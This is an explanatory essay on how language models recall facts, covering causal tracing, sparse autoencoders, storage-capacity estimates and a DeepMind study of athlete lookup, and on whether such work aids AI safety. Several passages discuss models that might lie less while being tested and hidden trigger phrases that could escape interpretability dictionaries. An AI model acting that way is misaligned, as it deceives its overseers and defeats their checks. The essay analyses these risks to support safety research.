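# Does explaining how language models recall facts matter for AI safety?

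## Factual recall and the two research aims

A language model recalls a fact when it produces one that it learned in training and that the prompt does not state. For example, given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", a model will usually continue with "France". Training adjusted the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicted its training text well. In the process, the weights came to store this fact and millions of others.

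Mechanistic interpretability examines the internal workings of a trained network to learn how it computes its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that AI safety motivates many studies in the field, because researchers hope that understanding a model's workings will make dangerous behavior easier to detect and control.

Researchers disagree about whether explaining factual recall helps AI safety. Some want an account of everything a model stores, including facts. Others want to explain only what bears on a particular danger, such as a model deceiving its users, pursuing a hidden objective, or holding knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Judging between these aims requires a rough idea of how recall works and what "explaining" it could mean.

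### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into four tokens. The transformer then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, of which the largest version of GPT-2 has 48.

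In every layer, two kinds of component add something to the vector at each position. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, so a head working at "of" may fetch something from "Tower". The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. If **x** is the vector at some position, **a** the contribution of the attention heads and **m** that of the MLP layer, then layer ℓ computes

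**x**(ℓ) = **x**(ℓ − 1) + **a**(ℓ) + **m**(ℓ)

The vector after any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus every contribution so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The numbers in it are activations, which change with the prompt, while the weights are fixed after training. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, here "of", into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and "France" gets the highest probability.

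In GPT-style models, a position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. At "Tower", the model therefore has no access to "country of", so anything it retrieves about the tower there cannot depend on the question.

### Causal tracing

Information about France enters the computation somewhere between "Tower" and the final vector. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called causal tracing to find out where. The method involves running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle".

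1. In the clean run they leave the prompt alone and record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run they add the same noise, but at one position and one layer they put the clean vector back, and they let the rest of the computation proceed from there.

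If the probability of "Seattle" climbs again in the third run, the restored vector carried information on which the answer depends. Repeating this for every position and layer gives a map of the places that matter. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) expresses the recovery as a percentage of what the noise destroyed:

100 × (P restored − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

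where P is the probability of the correct answer.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability that the largest GPT-2 assigned to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. The influence of this early site was a discovery, whereas a second group of influential vectors, in the last layers at the end of the prompt, was expected because the model makes its prediction there. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at the subject's last token, they recovered up to 6.6 points. When they restored only the attention contributions, they recovered 1.6.

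Meng and colleagues also froze the MLP layers at that token in their corrupted state and restored vectors as before. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers then no longer brought the answer back, so their effect must run through the MLP layers above them. They therefore hypothesized that the middle MLP layers act as a memory that takes in a pattern identifying the subject and outputs the subject's properties, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

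The map has held up outside GPT-2. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports the same two sites in all four of the newer models it traced, with the early site due mainly to MLP layers and the late one mainly to attention. But the map does not establish the hypothesis about memory, because tracing restores activations, and information can pass through a site without being stored in the weights there.

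### The three steps of recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a fact gets from the subject in a prompt to the model's answer. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Their account has three steps.

The first step is enrichment of the subject. Across the early layers, the vector at the subject's last token gains information about the subject. The researchers showed this by taking the vector partway through the model and converting it into words, as the model itself does only at the end. For "Iron Man" the top words included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens at that position also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling ten consecutive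 MLP layers early in the network cut that share by about 88%, whereas cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. This step is fact lookup, in which a name is turned into a representation of the model's stored information about the thing named.

Next, information about the relation ("is in the country of") passes to the last position. Geva and colleagues established the order using attention knockout, which stops the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a band of neighboring layers. Blocking the words of the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by as much as 60%, and this effect peaked at later layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before it receives any decisive information about the subject.

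Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the one attribute that fits the prompt. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the eventual answer was the top-ranked word in at least one layer's attention contribution to the last position, once that contribution was converted into words. The answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads select it rather than pass on the word that already ranked highest.

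In nearly a third of the prompts, the researchers saw no such extraction by attention. Geva and colleagues also note that converting an intermediate vector into words is approximate, and less accurate in the early layers, where enrichment begins. The account describes how two models that are now old and small usually reach a correct answer.

The third step is also more complicated than it sounds. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that some heads promote attributes of the Eiffel Tower (Paris, iron) even when the prompt asks for something else, some promote countries in general (Pakistan, China) whatever the subject, and others do both. MLP layers also promote countries. The model answers "France" because these contributions add up to favor it, although most of the components could not have picked it out alone.

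### Features, superposition and the tools for reading them

So far the vectors have been containers. Five further terms describe what is in them and how researchers get at it.

A feature is a property that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) takes this classic example as one of its starting points.

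In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Overlapping features interfere, since one active feature looks a little like several others, but this does little harm if each feature is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in a toy network with two dimensions and five features. When the features were often active, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Individual neurons in these models do respond to unrelated things, but that can have other causes.

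A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. For example, it might write the vector at "Tower" as a bit of *Paris* plus a bit of *landmark* plus a bit of *iron*. In the notation of *Math for AI safety* (2026), the task is to find, from the activations *y* alone, a dictionary Φ and a list of mostly zero coefficients *x* such that *y* ≈ Φ*x*. Researchers don't yet know whether the model uses these features or whether they are only a convenient set of coordinates. The rewriting also loses information. When OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million entries, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*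 (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025).

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. For example, a probe for grammatical number computes a weighted sum of the activations and predicts "plural" when the sum passes a threshold. Probes find correlations, so a probe may detect a property even if the model doesn't use it.

Steering goes beyond reading a model's activations and changes its behavior by adding or subtracting a direction in them. Researchers have found a direction that makes a chat model more likely to refuse requests when they add it and less likely when they subtract it. But Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also represent refusal in other forms.

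### Where a fact is, how the model finds it, what the model does with it

Talk of "explaining how models recall facts" runs together three questions.

One question is where in its weights the model stores a fact. Researchers try to answer it through fact localization, which means finding the layers, neurons or weights that a stored fact depends on. Causal tracing gives only indirect evidence about this. Geva and colleagues found that in 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some attention head had the link between subject and answer in its own weights, so the MLP layers are not the only store. Other researchers have overwritten facts by editing layers that tracing had not picked out.

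Even if we knew exactly which MLP layers add "France" to the vector at "Tower", we would still not know how they compute this from the tokens of the name, or how the same weights do it for a hundred thousand other names without mixing them up. Geva and colleagues' account of enrichment identifies the layers involved and their output, but not the computation. A Google DeepMind team later tried to fill this gap for athletes and their sports. The gap is typical of the field. Sharkey and colleagues observe that researchers have concentrated on the structure of activations and paid little attention to how the weights produce them.

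The last question is how the model uses a fact after recalling it. With "France" in its activations, a model can answer a quiz question, plan a trip, or name Belgium to mislead someone, and the lookup could be identical in all three cases.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Researchers can use a probe to establish that a vector carries "France" without knowing how the model put that information there. Using a part's output without explaining how the part computes it is called black-boxing, and much of the disagreement over factual recall is about whether safety research needs to explain lookup or can black-box it.

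### The two aims

The first aim is completeness. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, describe the field's goal as a full specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Elhage and colleagues give the safety argument for this aim, known as enumerative safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could begin to make claims of the form "no part of this model does X", and might catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Facts make the list very long. Elhage and colleagues note that language models can recall people as obscure as several of the paper's own authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens of text. It is also unclear when such a list would be finished. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that the builders of one SAE dictionary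 judged it orders of magnitude short of complete, without defining completeness precisely.

The second aim is targeted interpretability, which starts from one safety question and explains only as much of the model as that question requires. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model is lying looks inside it only for what distinguishes lies from honest answers. Because researchers have no real scheming model to practice on, they usually rely on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the safety goal. Barez and colleagues call the two aims "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability and list them among six orientations in current research.

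The two aims overlap in the methods they use. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between taking a network apart to find out what each component does and starting from a concept to find the component that matches it. A complete explanation requires the first approach. Targeted work relies mainly on the second but often uses tools from the first, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that an SAE only has to be trained once to supply millions of candidate directions, whereas a probe may need a purpose-built dataset for each new concept.

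### Three ways in which explaining recall could matter

Explaining how models recall facts could matter directly if some safety task cannot succeed without it. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is the obvious candidate, because the stored fact is itself the hazard. The link to lie detection is weaker, because a detector has to compare a model's output with what the model represents as true, and this may not require knowing how the model recalled the fact.

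Research on factual recall could matter for safety by transfer, meaning that its findings, tools or skills prove useful on a different problem. To credit it with a success in safety, one has to show that the success would have come later, or not at all, if the same people had started on the safety problem itself. Showing that both lines of work used the same tools is not enough.

Recall could also matter as a test of whether full understanding is possible. It suits that purpose well because the right answers are known, prompts are easy to write by the thousand, and the output is often a single token. If researchers can explain recall down to the weights, the aim of understanding models completely becomes much more credible. A failure would be harder to interpret. Most facts are arbitrary, in that nothing about the name "Eiffel Tower" implies France to someone who has never heard of it, so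 a network may have to memorize them one by one. Researchers might be unable to explain a computation made up of memorized exceptions even if they could explain the model's reasoning.

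## The case for accounting for everything a model stores

The argument for enumerative safety, and so for explaining everything in a model, facts included, runs in four steps:

1. The safety claims that matter most contain the word "never".
2. Tests only sample a model's behavior, so they cannot establish a claim of that kind.
3. A complete list of features would cover everything the model can do, which would give researchers a finite set of things to reason about.
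4. Researchers could then check every feature on the list.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes this as a "north star" for his team at the AI company Anthropic. He also calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and thinks there is a significant chance it won't work.

### Claims that contain "never"

Olah's examples are "a model will never lie" and "a model will never manipulate us". The first means that for every input *x* the model could receive, its response to *x* is not a deliberate lie. This is stronger than what machine learning researchers normally measure, which is how well a model does on average over some distribution of inputs. "Never" covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any the model met in training. Olah suggests that perhaps only deliberate failures count, so an honest mistake about a date would not refute the claim, but he finds it very unclear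 how to define "deliberate" formally.

Testing can't rule out rare lies. Suppose a company tries a million prompts, drawn at random from what users send, and finds no lies. If the model lied on three prompts in a million, the chance of this result would be (1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000, or about 5%, so the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But a model that answers a billion prompts a day could still lie nearly 3,000 times a day. The estimate also holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. A model that lies only when a prompt contains a particular phrase will pass unless a tester happens to include that phrase.

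A deceptive model might lie less often while it is being tested, and a low rate of lying in tests would then be poor evidence about the rate outside them. This matters even if models, like other technologies, don't have to meet the standard of "never". Regulators approve aircraft and medicines on evidence that failures are rare, and perhaps rare lies would be tolerable too. But that evidence is easier to get for an engine part, which doesn't fail less often while an inspector is watching.

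### Something to enumerate

A list of features would help because a model has far fewer features than possible states. A layer with 100 features, each either on or off, would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about a million trillion trillion, which is too many for anyone to inspect. But each state is a combination of the same 100 features. If researchers knew what each feature stood for and what it did, they would, in a sense, have covered every possible state, including those no test had ever produced.

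Because of superposition, a model doesn't give each feature its own neuron, so listing its neurons doesn't identify its features. This is why so much of the effort has gone into sparse autoencoders.

Critics question whether everything a model knows or does has to appear as a feature. Some knowledge may be tacit, meaning that a system behaves as if it followed a rule although no part of the system represents the rule. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through many possible continuations. If it prefers one move to another because of the result of a very long search, it may not represent the reason anywhere. Similarly, animals act roughly as if they were trying to maximize their offspring, though most surely don't represent that goal. If a language model's dishonesty were like this, a complete list of the model's features could contain nothing that looked like dishonesty.

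The objection seems fairly weak for facts, since the words that researchers read off the vector for "Iron Man" are about as explicit as stored knowledge could be. It is stronger for goals and habits of behavior, which are the dangers that enumerative safety is supposed to rule out. Defenders of enumerative safety can answer that even a tacit procedure consists of interacting features and weights, so a full account of the model would still describe it. That is probably right, but researchers would then have to enumerate circuits (groups of features and weights that together carry out a computation) as well as features.

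The same critics complain that a catalog of what a model stores does not explain how the model works. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that responds to mistakes in computer code. It is active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on a typo in ordinary English. When the researchers turned the feature up, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they turned it down on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to notice bugs, but it does not explain how the model notices them.

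A catalog can also grow without becoming more informative. The researchers trained three dictionaries of increasing size on the same model, and one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Suppose a model represents color and shape separately, with three colors and three shapes. Six features would describe these fully, but a bigger dictionary might list the nine combinations, and a big enough one could have an entry for every example it was trained on.

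The Anthropic team could reply that features sometimes do help to explain a computation. They gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", which the model completed with "sad". They then switched off each active feature in turn. The features that most affected the answer were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, so the model had apparently inferred John's mood before it reached the output. This explanation is partial because it covers only one layer and does not show how earlier layers computed either feature.

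### Why the facts decide whether the list is complete

The reliability of a claim that no feature does a certain thing depends on how complete the list of features is. If 1% of the features are missing from the list, the dangerous one may be among them.

Most of the missing features probably represent facts. Nobody knows how many features a model devotes to grammar, style or reasoning, but they are unlikely to outnumber the people, places, products and chemicals in its training text. Facts like the location of the Eiffel Tower seem harmless, but to leave the missing features off the list, researchers would need a way to know that all of them were harmless facts without identifying them. A rare name or date could also trigger a hidden behavior. Leaving the facts out is therefore safe only if the machinery for looking them up is separate enough from whatever produces dangerous behavior.

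Anthropic's researchers tested how complete their own list of features was in work first published in May 2024. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released that March and long since replaced. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live features.

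To look for a given concept, such as the physicist Richard Feynman, the researchers gave the model a phrase naming the concept and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

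Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often it came up in the text. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and found much the same pattern in all four. A dictionary with *N* live features had an even chance of including a concept that made up roughly one in *N* tokens, or slightly fewer. For the largest dictionary, that means a concept mentioned about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

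*Scaling Monosemanticity* also gives enough information to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a dictionary. The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of entries multiplied by the amount of training data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the entries, so the computation grows with the square of their number. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, about 83 times as many, would take roughly 7,000 times as much computation for a single layer. The researchers expected that getting every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had taken, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient methods.

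The borough test may exaggerate how much was missing. A model can represent a concept by combining features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. A borough without a feature of its own might be represented this way. It is also unclear why rarity matters. The language model itself may have no features for rare concepts, or the SAE may have seen too few examples to learn them, and the two explanations are hard to separate because both were trained on similar text. But neither possibility helps enumerative safety much. A person reading through the list of features would not find concepts that exist only as combinations.

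### How many facts could a model hold?

Information theory provides another way to estimate the length of the list. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and identifying one of *n* equally likely items takes log₂ *n* bits. A birthday chosen from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16 bits, and a college major chosen from 100 takes just under 7.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used this to measure how much knowledge a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a place of work determined by the employer. Because the details were random, a model had to memorize them rather than guess. They trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people, used the models' accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits they must have stored, and divided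 that by the number of parameters (individual weights).

The result was very close to 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, it fell to 1 bit. Even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits, so attention weights can evidently store facts when those layers are missing. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

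Real models probably store less than this. When seven out of every eight training tokens were filler and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special marker to the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

Other measurements give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings and measured memorization by how much the model helped compress each string. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their approach with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure evidently depends on what the model has to memorize and how it is trained. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and cites an estimate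 that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, would take a model with about a trillion parameters.

If a model with 70 billion parameters stores 2 bits in each, it stores 140 billion bits. If a fact takes 30 bits, which is enough to pick one item out of about a billion, the model could hold about 4.7 billion facts. A person who spent a minute on each fact and worked 2,000 hours a year could check 120,000 a year, so checking them all would take about 39,000 person-years. If an AI system could do each check for a tenth of a cent, checking them all would cost about $4.7 million.

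All of these inputs are uncertain, and 30 bits is a high figure for a fact. The invented biographies needed only 7 to 16 bits for each independent detail. Changing the assumptions gives the following range:

| Bits per parameter | Bits per fact | Facts stored | Person-years at one minute each | Cost at $0.001 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.3 billion | 19,000 | $2.3 million |
| 2 | 30 | 4.7 billion | 39,000 | $4.7 million |
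| 2 | 10 | 14 billion | 117,000 | $14 million |
| 3.6 | 10 | 25 billion | 210,000 | $25 million |

No team of people could do this, but automated checking looks affordable in every row of the table. Even for a model with a trillion parameters, it would cost about $67 million, assuming 2 bits per parameter and 30 bits per fact. So the number of facts is not what makes the project impractical.

The calculation, however, assumes that the checker already has 4.7 billion facts written out in plain language. Producing that list is the hardest part, and no known method can do it. Researchers could question the model, but they would find only the facts that they thought to ask about and that the model revealed. A complete SAE dictionary wouldn't be enough either. It might contain features for the Eiffel Tower and France, but the fact is the link between them, which is stored in the weights. Researchers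 would need to explain fact lookup to read that link from the weights.

### Checking the entries

Even if researchers had a complete list of a model's features, they would still need to know what each one meant. They usually work this out from the text on which the feature is most active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* names one feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because its strongest activations are almost all references to the bridge. When the feature is only weakly active, the text may be about another bridge or tourist attraction. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that such names create a false sense of security, because most of this feature's activations occur on text that has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge.

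The Anthropic team answers that the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does, and those do fit the label. This is reasonable, but to show that a model never deceives, researchers also need a deception feature that is active every time the model deceives. The team reports that this was harder to measure, partly because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept.

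Even a correct label may not show whether a feature is dangerous. Sonnet has a feature for the production of biological weapons, which a model might use to help with an attack or to recognize a request it should refuse. When the researchers asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature that did most to make it say "cannot" responds to drugs, violence, abuse and other harmful content. Removing that feature because of its label might have made the model more dangerous. *Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different.

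Critics of enumerative safety also argue that danger lies mostly in combinations of abilities and in context. A model that can write code, understand people and keep track of its own situation might be able to deceive someone, even though each of these abilities is harmless alone. Removing them would make the model much less useful. Some of the danger might also come from outside the model, as when it follows instructions that it finds in a document.

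The proponents of enumerative safety anticipated at least part of this. They expected any model that represents the world to represent unpleasant things too, and suggested that researchers might eventually claim that features for deceptive behavior play no part in certain circuits. This is more sensible than claiming that no such features exist, but it requires checking how features interact, and there are far more interactions than features. With 4.7 billion items, there are about 11 billion billion pairs. At a tenth of a cent per pair, checking them would cost around a hundred times the world's annual economic output, so researchers would have to know in advance which interactions they could ignore.

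One critic who had dismissed enumerative safety as hopeless softened his view after sparse autoencoders worked better than he had expected. He conceded that listing a model's features might be possible, but he still did not see how such a list could support an argument that the model is safe, partly because the dictionaries of features leave so much out. The dictionaries for Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so up to 35% might not correspond to any listed feature.

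He also worried about hidden triggers. If a model misbehaves only in response to a certain phrase, and researchers train an SAE on text without the phrase, the dictionary may have no feature for the misbehavior. This seems to me the most serious problem with the argument as it stands, because enumeration was meant to escape the limits of sampling, and an SAE learns its dictionary from a sample. However, the researchers trained their SAEs on text alone, and some of the features also responded to pictures of the same things. The dictionaries can therefore generalize well beyond their training data, but they might not do so for a trigger designed to be unusual.

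Olah hopes instead that features come in organized families, so that researchers could understand a model as they understand a large database, through its structure and without reading every entry. In image models, researchers have found groups of features that do the same job for different angles, sizes or colors. Some language models have neurons for a particular word in a particular language, which form a family that varies by word and language. In Sonnet's dictionary, the features nearest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away. Olah also notes that many features recur across image models. If the same holds for language models, work on one would carry over to others.

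Grouping features into families would probably help less with facts than with other features. The invented biographies are about as orderly as knowledge can be, with 20 million people who all have the same six attributes. Someone who knew this structure could tell what kind of fact each of the 120 million entries was, and could infer where people worked from who employed them, but would not know anyone's birthday. Knowing the structure may be enough for many safety purposes, since a researcher who knows that a family contains only birthdays has little reason to read them. But it is not enough if a single entry is dangerous, such as a step in making a pathogen stored among thousands of ordinary facts about biology.

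### Searching for danger directly

Olah has a separate argument against relying on top-down searches, in which researchers look inside the model only for the danger that worries them. If such searches were reliable, all of this effort would be unnecessary. But a network contains a great deal of computation that correlates with any plausible hypothesis, so a researcher who looks for something will often find apparent support for it even if the hypothesis is wrong.

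Olah gives the example of an image model that recognizes dogs and has a feature at some layer that detects dog heads. The layer just before it has features for snouts, fur, eyes and so on, which together predict a dog head very accurately. If a researcher trains a probe on that earlier layer, the probe will find a "dog head detector" there, although the model has not yet computed one. Olah proposes starting instead with small parts of the network, where researchers can use mathematical reasoning to establish what a circuit does, and building larger claims on those findings.

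This kind of mistake has happened in practice. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello that kept track of which pieces belonged to the player whose turn it was. Researchers had first assumed that it would represent whether each square held a black or a white piece, and they disagreed about whether it represented the board linearly at all. A method that did not start from an assumption about colors might have found the model's actual representation sooner.

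The Anthropic team had a similar experience with Sonnet. When they asked it to forget a word, it responded that it had, which is impossible for a model of this type. One of the active features was for inner conflict, which the researchers say they might not have predicted. When they turned this feature up, Sonnet responded with the word and an admission that it couldn't forget it. They also looked for useful directions top-down, by subtracting the activations on one set of examples from those on another. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to change the model's behavior as intended. But they used only a handful of examples for each direction, and they acknowledge that the method might work better with more.

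Olah's argument is a good reason to distrust a probe's label until someone has tested it, but a weaker reason to explain everything a model stores. Researchers corrected the mistake about Othello-GPT by working out how it represented the board, without listing all its other features. The probe in the dog example does pick out pictures of dogs, which may be all its user wants. It goes wrong when the cues it relies on appear without a dog, as in a picture of a fur coat next to a toy snout. A lie detector trained on examples could fail in the same way if the lies in those examples have something else in common, such as an unusual tone. To find out, researchers would have to explain what the detector responds to, which is much less work than accounting for several billion facts.

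## How far the attempt to explain factual recall got

A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda spent several months trying to explain how a model's weights look up facts, and published the results in December 2023 as a series of posts called Fact Finding. The team narrowed the lookup down to five layers of a small model but could not explain how those layers perform it.

Most circuits researchers had explained until then involved a handful of attention heads. Nanda's team wanted to study a computation spread over many neurons in superposition. Facts looked promising because there are always more of them to learn, so training should favor compressing them. Facts about people also helped because names share tokens. "Adam Smith", "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith" are different people, so a model cannot attach the facts to "Adam" or "Smith" alone.

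### Cutting the model down

The researchers chose Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, because smaller models could not do the task well for enough athletes. Each prompt gave one example about golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". From several thousand athletes in Wikidata, the researchers kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The threshold was meant to exclude most lucky guesses, since a model picking one of the three sports at random would be right about a third of the time, but some may have remained.

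The team then simplified the model piece by piece and checked how often the remainder still picked the right sport. (Layers are numbered from 0.)

1. One attention head in layer 16 did more than any other to carry the sport from the athlete's name to the end of the prompt. The team replaced everything from that layer on with a linear probe, which they built from the head's own weights instead of training it. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%.
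2. They applied the same probe to earlier layers. It was already right about 90% of the time at layer 6, and improved little after layer 8.
3. They removed the rest of the prompt and gave the model only the name. Accuracy dropped slightly, so the model looks up the sport whether or not anyone has asked about sports.
4. From layer 2 on, they replaced the output of the attention heads with its average, which removes whatever differs from one athlete to the next. With these simplifications combined, accuracy was 85% if they stopped at layer 6 and up to 94% if they included more layers.
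5. For names of two tokens, they found that the first two layers do little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname.

The reduced model takes this sum, passes it through MLP layers 2 to 6, which contain about 50,000 neurons, and reads off one of three sports. It was right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes, compared with about 33% for guessing. The study therefore shows with some precision where the model recalls this one kind of fact. The cutoff at layer 6 is partly a choice, however, because accuracy rose gradually and the team could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15.

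The researchers call the output of these layers a multi-token embedding. A transformer begins by looking up each token's starting vector in a table, and the early MLP layers seem to do the same for names that span several tokens. The resulting vector contains the person's sport, team and so on in a form that a linear probe can extract. Geva and colleagues had already described this enrichment step, but the researchers located it more exactly.

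### Why the lookup is hard

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but this tells us nothing about a Michael Duncan. A linear function *f* cannot respect this, because for any such function

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If *f* gives both players a high score for basketball, it must also give a high score to at least one of the mixed names. The model therefore needs something that responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together.

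A single neuron can do this, because neurons are not linear. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies an activation function. The simplest of these, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

outputs 1 if both names are present and 0 if only one or neither is. Pythia uses a smoother function called GELU, which can do much the same. A model with one such neuron per athlete would be easy to understand but would waste most of its capacity. The Google DeepMind team tested two hypotheses about how the neurons might share the work.

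### Single-step detokenization

On this hypothesis, each neuron detects several athletes at once. A neuron for Jordan and Duncan would respond whenever the first name is Michael or Tim and the surname is Jordan or Duncan, so it would also respond to "Tim Jordan" by mistake. But each athlete would activate a different set of neurons, and the combined output of those neurons would add up to the right facts while the mistakes averaged out. Every neuron would take its input directly from the name, and in principle a single layer could recall the facts.

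If so, the five MLP layers should not depend on one another. The team tested this by replacing the output each layer passed to each later layer with its average. Performance dropped significantly, and it dropped most when they cut the connections from layer 2. This result is not decisive on its own, because layer 2 might make the same change to every name and the later layers might merely rely on that change being present.

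Under the hypothesis, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about a given athlete, since recognizing the name is the same task each time. The team found nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan and measured how removing each neuron affected each one. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. Only the year the NBA drafted him (1984) and the year of one of his Olympic appearances (1992) showed a moderate correlation, perhaps because both are years. The test covered only one athlete, but the hypothesis predicted a high correlation for every athlete.

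Finally, the neurons that write the answer should compute the AND themselves. The team measured this with a quantity called non-linear excess. If *E* is a neuron's average activation, then for Michael Jordan it is

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither)

A perfect AND neuron scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A neuron that just adds up the names it recognizes scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The team compared the score before and after the activation function to estimate how much of the AND a neuron had computed and how much it had received from earlier neurons. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the AND signal that reached the important attention head came from the neurons that wrote to it directly. The researchers warn that this experiment required many subjective choices, though the result was similar when they varied them.

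They concluded that single-step detokenization was clearly false. The three tests have different weaknesses, and it is hard to think of a version of the hypothesis that would pass all three.

### Hash and lookup

A hash function turns inputs into outputs that look random, so even similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Under the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, the earlier MLP layers scramble each name in this way, giving "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Jordan" nearly perpendicular vectors. The later layers, which do the lookup, can then contain a basketball neuron that responds to the scrambled vectors of basketball players but not to those of mixed names like "Tim Jordan". All the knowledge would be in these later layers, since even a layer with random weights should be fairly good at scrambling.

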